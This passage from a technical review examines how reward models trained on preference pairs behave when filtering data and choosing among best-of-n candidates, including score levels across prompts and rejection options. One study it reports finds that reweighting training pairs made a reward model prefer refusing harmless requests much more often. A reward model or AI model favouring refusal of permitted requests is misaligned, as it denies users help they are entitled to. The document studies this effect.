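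### How the mix of pairs can change a ranking

If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the model can represent them, adding more comparisons between bad responses doesn't change the best-fitting gaps between scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that when preferences don't fit the formula, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution of responses that annotators compared.

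The proof sets the derivative of the loss with respect to each score to zero. At that point, the total number of wins the model predicts for each response across its comparisons equals the actual total. If the model can't match every pair separately, it still matches these totals, which depend on each response's opponents.

A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a factual question has three answers: one correct but curt, one wrong but polite, and one wrong and rude. Some annotators don't check facts, and their votes come out as follows:

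- The correct answer beats the polite wrong one 60% of the time.
- The correct answer beats the rude wrong one 80% of the time.
- The polite wrong answer beats the rude wrong one 95% of the time, because tone is all that separates them.

No set of scores fits all three figures. Under Bradley–Terry, 60% and 95% would imply that the correct answer beats the rude one 97% of the time. Now keep 100 comparisons of the correct answer with each wrong one, and vary how often annotators compare the two wrong answers with each other:

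| Comparisons between the two wrong answers | Share of all comparisons | Score of the correct answer minus score of the polite wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.41 |
| 200 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,800 | 90% | −0.14 |

With more than 200 comparisons between the two wrong answers, the model ranks the polite one first, even though a majority prefers the correct answer to either of them. At exactly 200, the model gives the correct answer a 50% chance of beating the polite answer and a 90% chance of beating the rude one. These probabilities predict 140 wins for the correct answer, which matches its actual total of 60 against the polite answer and 80 against the rude one.

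In the previous section, a wrong answer that had beaten many worse ones scored highest early in training but not later. Here, neither more training nor a bigger network fixes the reversal, because no other set of scores, with one score per answer, fits the votes better. The percentages are invented, so the example shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is common. It requires votes that depart from the formula in a particular way, and far more comparisons between bad responses than comparisons of other kinds.

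Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the vote directly. It can fit rates of 60%, 80% and 95% at once, so the mix of pairs matters much less. But it doesn't produce the score for a single response that filtering requires.

### Choosing the best of several before making a pair

Developers can reduce the share of pairs with two bad responses by sampling more responses per prompt. In a common recipe, they sample N responses, mark the best as preferred, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. Both responses in such a pair are bad only if all N are bad. If one response in five is acceptable and the samples are independent, that happens 64% of the time with N = 2, 41% with N = 4 and 3% with N = 16. If the language model never gives an acceptable response to a prompt, every pair for that prompt contains two bad responses, whatever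 N is.

Pukdee and colleagues work out what a reward model learns from such data. When the rejected response is an independent sample, the best-fitting score is

r(x,y) = log(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) + c(x),

where P_base is the probability of sampling y and P_best is the probability that y is the best of N samples. If each individual response is rare, this is approximately (N − 1) log F(y) plus a constant for the prompt, where F(y) is the share of samples that are no better than y. The score therefore ranks responses to one prompt correctly, but it reflects only their position among the other samples. With N = 4, a response better than 90% of the samples scores 3 ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 1.76 above the median one, whether the samples are wrong times for Singapore or good explanations of photosynthesis.

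The gap between good responses and the better bad ones also shrinks when most samples are bad. Consider a typical good response and a bad one that beats 90% of the other bad ones, again with N = 4. The formula gives a gap of 1.53 between them if half of the samples are good, but only 0.35 if 2% are good, because fewer samples fall between them. The good response still scores higher, but a smaller estimation error is enough to reverse the order.

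Adding bad responses can still help, depending on what the reward model has to distinguish. Pukdee and colleagues changed the mix of sampled responses for a safety dataset, forming pairs from four samples each time. Accuracy rose most when they added responses from around the 15th percentile of quality and fell substantially when they added responses from around the 85th. They attribute the gain to responses that are flawed but not dangerous, which fall between the harmful and the acceptable ones and widen the gap that matters for safety. On a dataset of general requests, adding middling and good responses lowered accuracy. The safety result doesn't isolate the effect of pairs of bad responses, because adding low-quality samples also produces more pairs of a good response with a bad one.

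A larger N also has a drawback, because the pairs concentrate on the best responses and the model trains on fewer comparisons among the others. A large N still helped when labels were scarce. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

### Tracing a side effect to particular pairs

The retraining test from the previous section must be repeated for every type of pair. Wang, Donoway and Murfet instead estimate the effect of every training pair from a single trained model, using a quantity called a susceptibility.

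They start from the trained weights and take many small, noisy training steps around them, which gives a cloud of slightly different models that all fit the data about equally well. For each one they record the loss on every training pair and the loss on a benchmark. The susceptibility of a pair is

χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss).

If the models that fit a certain pair unusually well also do well on the benchmark, the covariance is positive and χ is negative, so giving that pair more weight in training should lower the benchmark loss. If χ is positive, giving the pair more weight should raise it.

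Wang, Donoway and Murfet computed this for 74,508 pairs and a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They used the results to reweight the pairs so that the model would rely less on length and formatting, and then retrained it. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test comparisons where the wrong response was longer or better formatted, but fell by 14 points on the easy comparisons, where style favours the right response.

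The reweighting had a much worse side effect on easy comparisons that test whether a model wrongly prefers refusing a harmless request, where accuracy fell by 44.1 points. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When the researchers set it back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points. So the method can link a change on some prompts to a small class of training pairs on other prompts, and retraining can confirm the link.

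The same calculation could test pairs of bad responses, using a benchmark of comparisons between a plain acceptable response and a polished unacceptable one. If pairs of bad responses had a higher average χ than pairs of good responses with similar differences in length and tone, the model would be learning to overrate polish from the bad pairs. Retraining without those pairs would check the estimate. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive a similar influence for pairs that annotators mark as equally good, and use it to choose the ties that most reduce a model's reliance on misleading features.

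The estimates are approximate, and the bias of the sampling procedure is not well understood. They also take a lot of computing, about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips for the 9-billion-parameter model. The weights computed for that model also worked on its 2- and 27-billion-parameter relatives, with gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points on the hard comparisons, so a smaller model from the same family might be enough to compute them. On a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points.

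## Can scores be compared across prompts and cut off at one threshold?

Suppose a reward model gives the following scores to the two wrong times for Singapore and the two correct explanations of photosynthesis. A developer keeps every response that scores above 1.0:

| Response | Correct? | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10pm" | no | 2.0 | yes |
| "8pm" | no | 0.9 | no |
| Fuller explanation | yes | 0.8 | no |
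| Plainer explanation | yes | −0.3 | no |

The one response the developer keeps is wrong, even though the model ranks both pairs correctly and both gaps are 1.1, which matches a three-to-one vote. Moving the cutoff doesn't help, because any cutoff low enough to keep a correct explanation also keeps both wrong times. Subtracting 3 from both Singapore scores would let a cutoff of −0.5 separate right from wrong, but the Bradley–Terry loss is the same with or without this per-prompt shift.

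The algebra shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on the levels that trained networks assign to different prompts, which researchers have measured. The answer matters most for filtering training data, but also for withholding a best-of-n winner that scores too low and for blocking a response as unsafe.

### The advice to filter only within prompts

Wang and colleagues, who built the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, advise against absolute cutoffs on Bradley–Terry scores. They describe the scores as uncalibrated, meaning the scores have no set range, and consider them suitable only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to the same prompt.

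They recommend regression for filtering by an absolute standard. A regression reward model learns from ratings of single responses by minimising the squared difference between its score and the annotators' rating. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and the model's scores mostly stay in that range. A developer can therefore require a score of at least 3 ("mostly helpful") before looking at any scores. Regression also penalises adding the same amount to every score for a prompt. If a response has a rating of 1 and a score of 1, adding 2 to the score raises its loss from 0 to 4.

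Regression and Bradley–Terry models rank responses about equally well. The best regression model reached 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch reached 92.7. But RewardBench only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure the level of the scores.

The history of their best model shows how far that level can drift. Wang and colleagues started it from the regression model, whose scores lay mostly between 0 and 4, and then trained it on comparisons. Nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss held the scores to the old scale, and on RewardBench they ended up between −33.50 and 2.654. (A final step, which exaggerated the change in the weights, may have widened the range.)

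Wang and colleagues also report that a RewardBench response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one of its pair, and conclude that nobody can judge a response by its score alone. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a perfectly calibrated scoring method would have such a score, at the point where the distributions of preferred and rejected responses cross. The rejected responses are also not all bad, since some RewardBench pairs contain a good response and a great one. The advice is based on these properties of the scores, and Wang and colleagues did not test it by filtering a dataset.

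### Filtering a pool of responses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested score comparisons across prompts with a protocol they call Poolwise. They pool the responses to many prompts, keep the 30% with the highest scores, and average the human ratings of those responses. Their main pool comes from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. It has 378 prompts with four responses each, and a single annotator rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4.

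Keeping 30% of the responses at random gives an average rating of 2.83. Sorting by the human ratings gives 3.73, the highest possible. Selecting with each of six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gives averages of 3.20 to 3.33, which is 41 to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

Some of that improvement would come from ranking responses correctly within each prompt. To measure how much the level of the scores adds, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed it. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve more responses, scored those too, and subtracted their average score from the score of every response in the pool. A per-prompt shift c(x) raises the average and the individual scores equally, so the subtraction cancels it exactly without changing any ranking within a prompt.

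If the levels had been pure noise, removing them should have improved the selection, or at least not harmed it. Instead the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models:

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating, original scores | Change after subtraction | Share of the advantage over random lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preferences | 3.27 | −0.33 | 74% |
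| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | preferences | 3.24 | −0.26 | 64% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | preferences | 3.20 | −0.15 | 39% |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 25% |
| URM-8B | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 33% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 14% |

The models that learned from preferences lost the largest share of their advantage, although preferences leave the level open. For the first Skywork model, most of the benefit of filtering came from a quantity that its training data did not determine. (The comparison between the two groups is rough, because the models differ in much else, and two of the rating-trained ones had seen HelpSteer ratings during training.)

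The subtraction replaced 23 to 50% of the selected responses. The replacements had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they replaced. This happened because the subtraction gives every prompt the same baseline, so the best of four bad responses looks as good as the best of four excellent ones and better than the second best of the excellent ones. After the subtraction, 28 to 91 more of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the worst candidates. The centring penalty builds the same assumption of equal baselines into training.

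Other pools gave similar results. In one, a program checked whether responses followed explicit instructions, and the share of selected responses that passed fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. In a pool of news summaries, the amount of important content in the selected summaries fell for five of the six models, clearly for four, and barely changed for ArmoRM. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two general-purpose language models asked to rate the HelpSteer responses, also selected worse responses after the subtraction.

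The original scores are useful across prompts but far from ideal. Keeping each prompt's ranking but using the known ratings to choose how many responses to take from each prompt would raise the selection's average rating by 0.36 to 0.48. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from comparisons between prompts, though some of the shortfall is unavoidable because one annotator's rating is a noisy measure of quality.

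### Training with and without the level

The public models differ in their data and their training, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own. They used the fact that the squared error of a regression model splits into two parts. Take n responses to one prompt, with scores r and ratings h, and write e = r − h for the errors. Then

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²,

where a bar means the average over the n responses. The first part measures errors in the differences between responses. The second measures the error in their overall level.

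If "10pm" has a rating of 1 and "8pm" a rating of 0, and the model scores them 3 and 2, both scores are 2 too high. The first part is 0, and the second is the squared difference between the mean score and the mean rating, (2.5 − 0.5)² = 4. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores changes only the second part.

They trained three versions of each model. One used the correct average rating h̄ for each prompt, another used the average rating of some other prompt, and the last dropped the second part altogether, so that its loss ignored the level just as the Bradley–Terry loss does. The training data were 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and the test data were 1,123 further prompts. The results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs, were:

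| Average rating used in training | Average rating of the selected 30% | Pairs ranked correctly within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Another prompt's | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% |

The version that ranked responses best within prompts selected the worst set. Teaching the correct level improved the selection in every run, by 0.11 to 0.12 points, but made ranking slightly worse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters showed the same pattern. A developer who chose between these models using a benchmark such as RewardBench would pick the wrong one for filtering.

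In a second experiment, which included the Bradley–Terry loss, models were trained on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested on the same HelpSteer pool of 378 prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected by the version with correct averages had a mean rating of 3.222, compared with 3.042 for the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.180 points (95% interval 0.124 to 0.244). When the two models only had to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was 0.016, indistinguishable from zero. The Bradley–Terry model was about as good at choosing within a prompt but clearly worse at choosing across prompts, though it still beat random selection by about 0.21 points.

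The missing level information probably explains only part of the deficit. The regression version without averages also had no information about the level, yet its selection averaged 3.162, which is 0.120 above the Bradley–Terry model's. The regression version learned from differences in ratings and the Bradley–Terry model from preferences, and their training settings also differed. In addition, squared error is smallest at a finite score gap, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap widens.

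One measurement suggests that the Bradley–Terry scores drifted more between prompts than the regression model's scores did. At 0.6 billion parameters, differences between prompts accounted for 60 to 76% of the variance in the Bradley–Terry scores on HelpSteer, compared with 42 to 48% for the regression model with correct averages.

### Why an undetermined level can still be informative

A different experiment shows that the level of Bradley–Terry scores follows a pattern. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the average score of a language model's responses from the prompt alone. They note that this average may not be predictable, because the Bradley–Terry model does not determine it.

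The experiment used 4,000 prompts about coding, mathematics, following instructions and general chat, with 32 responses to each sampled from five language models. Three public Bradley–Terry reward models scored every response. A separate network turned each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a linear formula was fitted on half the prompts to predict the average score from those numbers. On the other half, the formula explained 46 to 59% of the variance in average scores for one reward model, 29 to 45% for another and 22 to 44% for the third. No formula could have done this if each prompt had its own random c(x) that outweighed everything else. For two of the reward models, though, the formula explained less than a fifth of the variance among mathematics prompts.

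Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Reward models see many prompts with only a few responses each, so a single scale for all prompts may be the easiest way to generalise. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts' scales a common point.

A reward model can learn a common scale across prompts, as in the error-counting example from the previous section. That model learned to subtract about 0.55 per factual error, so the two compared responses scored −0.55 and −1.65. An error-free response to any other prompt scores 0, so a cutoff at −0.3 separates it from both, even though no annotator compared responses to different prompts. The overall level of a prompt's scores is informative here because it reflects how many errors the responses contain.

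Now suppose the model also has a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length in words. This feature adds the same amount to both scores in a pair, so it cancels and training never changes its weight. If the weight started at −0.01 per word, a correct answer to a 100-word prompt scores −1.0 and falls below the cutoff, and no amount of comparison data would correct this. In a real network, prompt and response features share weights, so training can also change the prompt's contribution to the score by accident.

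This is how Wang and colleagues can be right about the loss while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski find useful levels. The loss does not fix the level, but what the model learns about quality from pairs on other prompts carries over and makes the level somewhat informative. How informative it is depends on what the model can learn from those pairs. The model learns nothing about being off-topic from comparing two off-topic responses, so if most pairs for some kind of prompt are like that, its scores for off-topic responses to those prompts may stay too high. This last point is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

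A predictable level isn't necessarily correct, since a penalty on long prompts would be easy to predict too. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sent each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted average score, allowing for cost, and this worked well. But that result doesn't show that the levels are correct, because c(x) cancels when language models are compared on the same prompt.

The measurements by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski contain signs of both real content and leftovers. To test for real content, they correlated each prompt's average score on half of its responses with its average human rating on the other half. On HelpSteer, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 correlation between the human ratings of the two halves. The network needs the prompt to produce these correlations. Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction lowered the correlation between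 average scores and average ratings, now computed over all of a prompt's responses, from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

In one test, 356 prompts from HelpSteer2 were split by length into two halves. All 17 reward models tested gave lower scores to responses to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of the two halves barely differed. For ten of the models, the drop in score was clearly larger than any drop in the ratings. A single cutoff would therefore reject more responses to long prompts than the human ratings justify.

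The scores also vary more between prompts than the ratings do:

| Dataset | Share of variance between prompts, reward models and judges | Share of variance between prompts, human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 45 to 65% (18 models) | 26% |
| HelpSteer2 | 34 to 64% (6 models) | about 0% |

On HelpSteer, noise in the single ratings explains part of the difference. Correcting for it raises the between-prompt share of variance in human ratings to 32–55%, depending on the method. On HelpSteer2, annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which may have pushed the ratings apart and hidden real differences between prompts. Even so, if a third or more of a reward model's variance is between prompts, where raters saw almost no difference, the model is probably adding differences that don't reflect quality.

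### Moving a cutoff to new prompts

A developer usually sets a cutoff on one set of prompts and applies it to others. For each of the six models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the cutoff that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same cutoffs kept 26 to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60% for five of the models and 32 to 33% for the sixth, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

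The cutoff may keep more responses on HelpSteer2 because the dataset contains better ones. The selected HelpSteer2 responses had an average helpfulness of 3.19 to 3.39, close to the 3.17 to 3.38 on the prompts where the cutoff was set. But 3.4 to 8.5% of them were rated below 2, compared with 0.4 to 3.1% on the original prompts (0.4% is about one response). A cutoff that lets through few bad responses on one dataset may therefore let through a several times larger share on another, even if the average quality is similar.

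Developers usually calibrate scores by fitting a curve from scores to ratings on some labelled responses. The curve might show that a score of 1.0 corresponds to a 70% chance of being acceptable. But a single rising curve for all prompts never changes the order of the responses, so "10pm" in the opening example would still rank above both correct explanations.

Correcting the order requires information about the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted several formulas that combined a response's score with the average score of the twelve additional responses, or with features of the prompt. None clearly improved on the original scores for new prompts. They also tried subtracting only a fraction of the average score. The best fraction was zero for every model except one, where it was a tenth on one half of the data. Part of each prompt's level is probably spurious, but these methods could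 not separate it from the useful part.

### A good overall correlation can hide poor rankings

Correlating scores with human ratings over a large set of responses can mislead a developer who is checking a scoring method before relying on a cutoff, as Landesberg (2026) shows in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The scores in that paper came from OpenAI's GPT-5, which graded responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 isn't a Bradley–Terry model, but its scores have the same two components, a level for each prompt and differences between responses to the same prompt.

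The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.27 once each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. When the judge picked the best of the four responses, its picks improved on random choice by only 21.0% as much as perfect picks would have.

The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompts and the correlation within them:

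r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19).

The numbers under the roots are shares of variance. The judge's variance was 74% between prompts and 26% within them, and the reference scores' variance was 81% and 19%. With r_within = 0.27, the second term is only about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better responses overall, which helps with filtering but not with best-of-n. If the problem lies in the measure, other judges should have it too. A smaller test covered four other judges and a newer version of GPT-5, and all five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The best, GPT-5.2, had 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts.

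The ranking was weak partly because the judge used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied in two thirds of cases. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which response was better raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21.1% to 61.2%.

Landesberg's data also included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, and adding these raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82. When the judge gave two responses different scores, it ordered them correctly 98.2% of the time if one was ordinary and the other unhelpful, but 67.6% of the time if both were ordinary. A cutoff that catches blatant failures can therefore do well on a test and still be unreliable for responses that are wrong in less obvious ways, like a confident but incorrect time for Singapore.

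### What the filtering experiments leave open

None of these studies isolates the effect of pairs of unacceptable responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski varied whether a model learned the level, not whether its training data contained such pairs. But their pools include prompts where every response failed. In the instruction-following pool, all six responses failed the program's strict check for 54 of the 541 prompts, and all six passed for 218. Those 218 prompts supply 1,308 passing responses, more than enough to fill the 974 places in the selection, so a good scoring method would not need to keep any response to the 54. One could measure the harm directly by training reward models with and without pairs of unacceptable responses and counting how many responses to those 54 prompts each model keeps.

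Tests that only compare responses to the same prompt cannot detect this harm, because a prompt whose responses are all equally bad has no correct ranking to test against. The HelpSteer pool contains 57 prompts whose four responses all have the same rating. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scoring methods by the quality of pooled selection instead of accuracy within prompts, the selected responses were 0.040 points better on new prompts. The advantage disappeared when the 57 prompts were excluded.

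It is also unclear how much a language model improves when its training data is filtered better. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered the same training pool twice, once by the original scores and once by the scores minus each prompt's level. The two selections had little overlap. They then used DPO to train a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on each selection. Neither trained model did better than the other according to two judge models, and neither beat the starting model by more than about a percentage point. But one judge gave the same verdict in both response orders on only 22 to 27% of the prompts, and the other on only 8 to 12%, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

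## What happens in best-of-n when every candidate is unacceptable?

Best-of-n always returns a response, even if all n are bad. If a language model answers the Singapore question 32 times and gets the time wrong every time, the system returns the wrong answer with the highest score. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answer scores highest, so best-of-n doesn't need a zero point to find the best candidate. But without one, nobody can tell from the scores that the best candidate was unacceptable.

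It is common for every candidate to be unacceptable when prompts are hard for the model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses public records of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, attempting 128 mathematics problems thousands of times each. On average, 27% of its attempts were right. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer on 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. For the remaining 39%, best-of-10 has only wrong answers to choose from.

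A developer may want the system to withhold its answer when every candidate is unacceptable, or to stop sampling as soon as it finds an acceptable one. Both rules require comparing the best score with a threshold for acceptability, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide.

### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, get that standard from annotators by adding an outside option to each comparison that lets them reject every response shown.

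Their model comes from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose among alternatives. Each response has a value v(x,yᵢ) to annotators, plus random noise. Rejecting everything also has a value, C(x), which depends on the prompt, plus noise of its own. The annotator picks whichever option has the highest total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing response i is

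P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(C(x)) + Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)).

Now write Rᵢ = vᵢ − C(x) and divide the top and bottom by exp(C(x)):

P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)) and P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)).

The reward for response i is Rᵢ = ln(P(i) / P(reject all)), where P(i) is the probability that an annotator chooses it and P(reject all) is the probability that they reject every response. The outside option, rejecting everything, acts as an extra response that appears in every comparison and always scores 0. Among annotators who don't reject everything, the choice between two responses still follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

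Suppose 40 annotators see each of the two familiar pairs:

| Pair | Chose the first | Chose the second | Rejected both | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10pm" and "8pm" | 3 | 1 | 36 | −2.48 and −3.58 |
| Fuller and plainer explanation | 27 | 9 | 4 | 1.91 and 0.81 |

Both gaps are still ln 3 ≈ 1.10, but the rejections now put one pair's scores below 0 and the other's above it. A per-prompt shift would now change the training loss. Adding 3 to both Singapore scores would lower the predicted share of rejections from 90% to 31%, which fits the votes much worse.

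If an annotator sees only one response, the model gives a probability of σ(R) that the annotator accepts it. R > 0 therefore means more than half of annotators would accept the response by the standard they apply to that prompt. Rho and Lee expect this standard to be higher for a factual question than for a creative request. A poem and a date that both score 0.5 exceed the standards for their prompts by the same margin but aren't necessarily equally good.

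The model underrates responses that resemble each other. Suppose half of all annotators would accept either of two nearly identical answers, and the other half would reject both. Each answer gets a quarter of the choices, so its score is ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ −0.69, although half of the annotators find it acceptable. The cause is the assumption of independent noise, which implies that annotators become more likely to accept a bad response as they see more of them. But a person who knows the time in Singapore would reject ten wrong answers as readily as one. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation, and say that handling similar responses would require a richer model of the noise.

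Rho and Lee also warn developers not to rebalance the data by dropping rejections until the three choices are about equally frequent, even if annotators reject most pairs. Dropping half of the rejections adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to every score, so responses whose correct score is between −0.69 and 0 would count as acceptable. They would rather treat a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs more training.

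### Why the risk of false acceptance grows with n

A reward model with a zero point still makes errors, including false acceptances, in which the winner of best-of-n scores above 0 although its true R is below 0. Rho and Lee argue that false acceptances become more likely on hard prompts as n grows.

Suppose that no candidate is acceptable, and that each one independently has a 5% chance of scoring above 0 by mistake. The chance that at least one of n does so is 1 − 0.95^n:

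| n | Chance of a false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 32 | 81% |

The general argument allows for a few acceptable candidates. If their number stays fixed, adding an unacceptable candidate can raise the risk of a false acceptance but can't lower it. If the winner was already a false acceptance, it either stays the winner or loses to the new candidate, so the result is still a false acceptance. If the winner was acceptable, or scored below 0, the new candidate may turn the result into a false acceptance. On a hard prompt, nearly every extra candidate is unacceptable.

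The risk doesn't have to keep rising as n grows. Suppose one response in 100 is acceptable, and the reward model always scores acceptable responses above unacceptable ones. With the same 5% error rate, the risk rises to about 59% near n = 35, then falls to 36% at n = 100, because large samples usually contain an acceptable response. Rho and Lee limit their claim to values of n too small for this decline to occur.

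The 5% example also assumes the same error rate on every prompt. If the reward model passed every bad response on 5% of prompts and none on the others, the average risk would be 5% for every n. Real reward models presumably fall between these two cases, so the risk should rise more slowly with n than in the table.

### A cutoff that rises with n

Rho and Lee's remedy is to require a higher score when there are more candidates. Let F(r) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score r or less. For a single response, the chance of scoring at or below 0 is F(0). For n independent responses, the chance that all of them score at or below a cutoff τ is [F(τ)]^n. They choose τ so that the two are equal:

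[F(τ)]^n = F(0).

In the 5% example, F(0) is 0.95. With n = 16, keeping the chance that at least one bad response passes at 5% requires F(τ) = 0.95^(1/16) ≈ 0.9968, so only 0.32% of bad responses can pass the cutoff instead of 5%.

The system generates candidates in batches and checks the best one so far after each batch. If it clears the cutoff for the current number of candidates, sampling stops and the system returns it. If no candidate has cleared the cutoff by the last batch, the system can withhold its answer. (Checking repeatedly gives bad candidates more than one chance. With two batches of 16, the overall risk in the example is 7.4%, not 5%.)

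To estimate F, Rho and Lee need a set of hard prompts. They generate 150 responses to each candidate prompt, count how many score above 0, and keep the prompt if a statistical test shows that fewer than 5% of its responses are acceptable. With their settings, a prompt qualifies only if at most one of the 150 responses scores above 0.

But that count relies on the same reward model whose errors the cutoff is meant to control. If the model wrongly passes 5% of the bad responses to some prompt, seven or eight of the 150 will typically score above 0, and the prompt will almost certainly not qualify as hard. The calibration therefore leaves out the prompts where false acceptances are most likely. A check against human judgments, or any other measure independent of the reward model, would avoid this.

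### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. They trained a language model with 270 million parameters to write positive reviews, then gave it the openings of negative ones to continue. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true score of each continuation, from −1 for certainly negative to 1 for certainly positive, with anything above 0 counting as acceptable. To simulate an annotator's choice, they added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of 0, and recorded which scored highest. The reward model learned from 10,000 such choices.

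These simulated annotators are very noisy. Under the formula, they would reject a pair only 58% of the time even if both continuations had the worst possible score of −1. But their labels exactly follow the choice model that the reward model assumes, which real annotators' labels wouldn't.

With ordinary best-of-n, the number of false acceptances rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32. With the rising cutoff and two batches of 16, which Rho and Lee call the alignment guardrail, it was 63. They also tested a faster version that stops as soon as the best candidate scores above 0:

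| | Best-of-32, cutoff 0 | Guardrail | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, above the cutoff | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable, above the cutoff | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Unacceptable, below the cutoff | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Acceptable, below the cutoff | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Rho and Lee write that they used 1,000 test prompts, but every column adds up to 2,000. The 88.0% precision they report for best-of-32 matches 1,539 out of 1,749 responses, which is more than the stated number of prompts. They don't explain the difference. If 2,000 is the right denominator, false acceptances rose from 5.2% of cases to 10.5%. Dividing by 1,000 would double both figures.

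This rise in false acceptances happened because best-of-n selects the highest of several noisy scores, and a high score is partly luck. The missing zero point of Bradley–Terry scores can't explain it, because the reward model had learned a zero point from the outside option. A more accurate reward model would reduce the effect, but a better zero point wouldn't prevent it.

The responses' average true score increased with n, reaching 0.486 at n = 32, so the rise does not mean that the responses got worse either. The reward model became worse at flagging the remaining failures. At n = 32, 387 of the winners were unacceptable, and more than half of them scored above 0. A plain Bradley–Terry system, which has no meaningful cutoff, would have returned all 387.

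The guardrail reduced false acceptances by 70%, but it withheld 884 responses, most of which (548) were acceptable. Rho and Lee describe the loss of quality as negligible because the average true score fell only to 0.466. That average probably includes the withheld responses, since the ones that passed were acceptable more often than before. A medical information service might accept losing that many good responses to avoid bad ones, but a film-review generator would not. The faster version cut the average running time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, with slightly more false acceptances than ordinary best-of-32.

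The experiment doesn't compare the rising cutoff with a fixed one that withholds the same number of responses. A fair test needs that comparison because any stricter cutoff reduces false acceptances by withholding more. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the outside option improves on ordinary comparisons, because every system in the table used the same reward model.

### When extra candidates make the winner worse

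False acceptance concerns a system's verdict on the winner. Several studies from 2026 ask when the winner itself gets worse as n grows.

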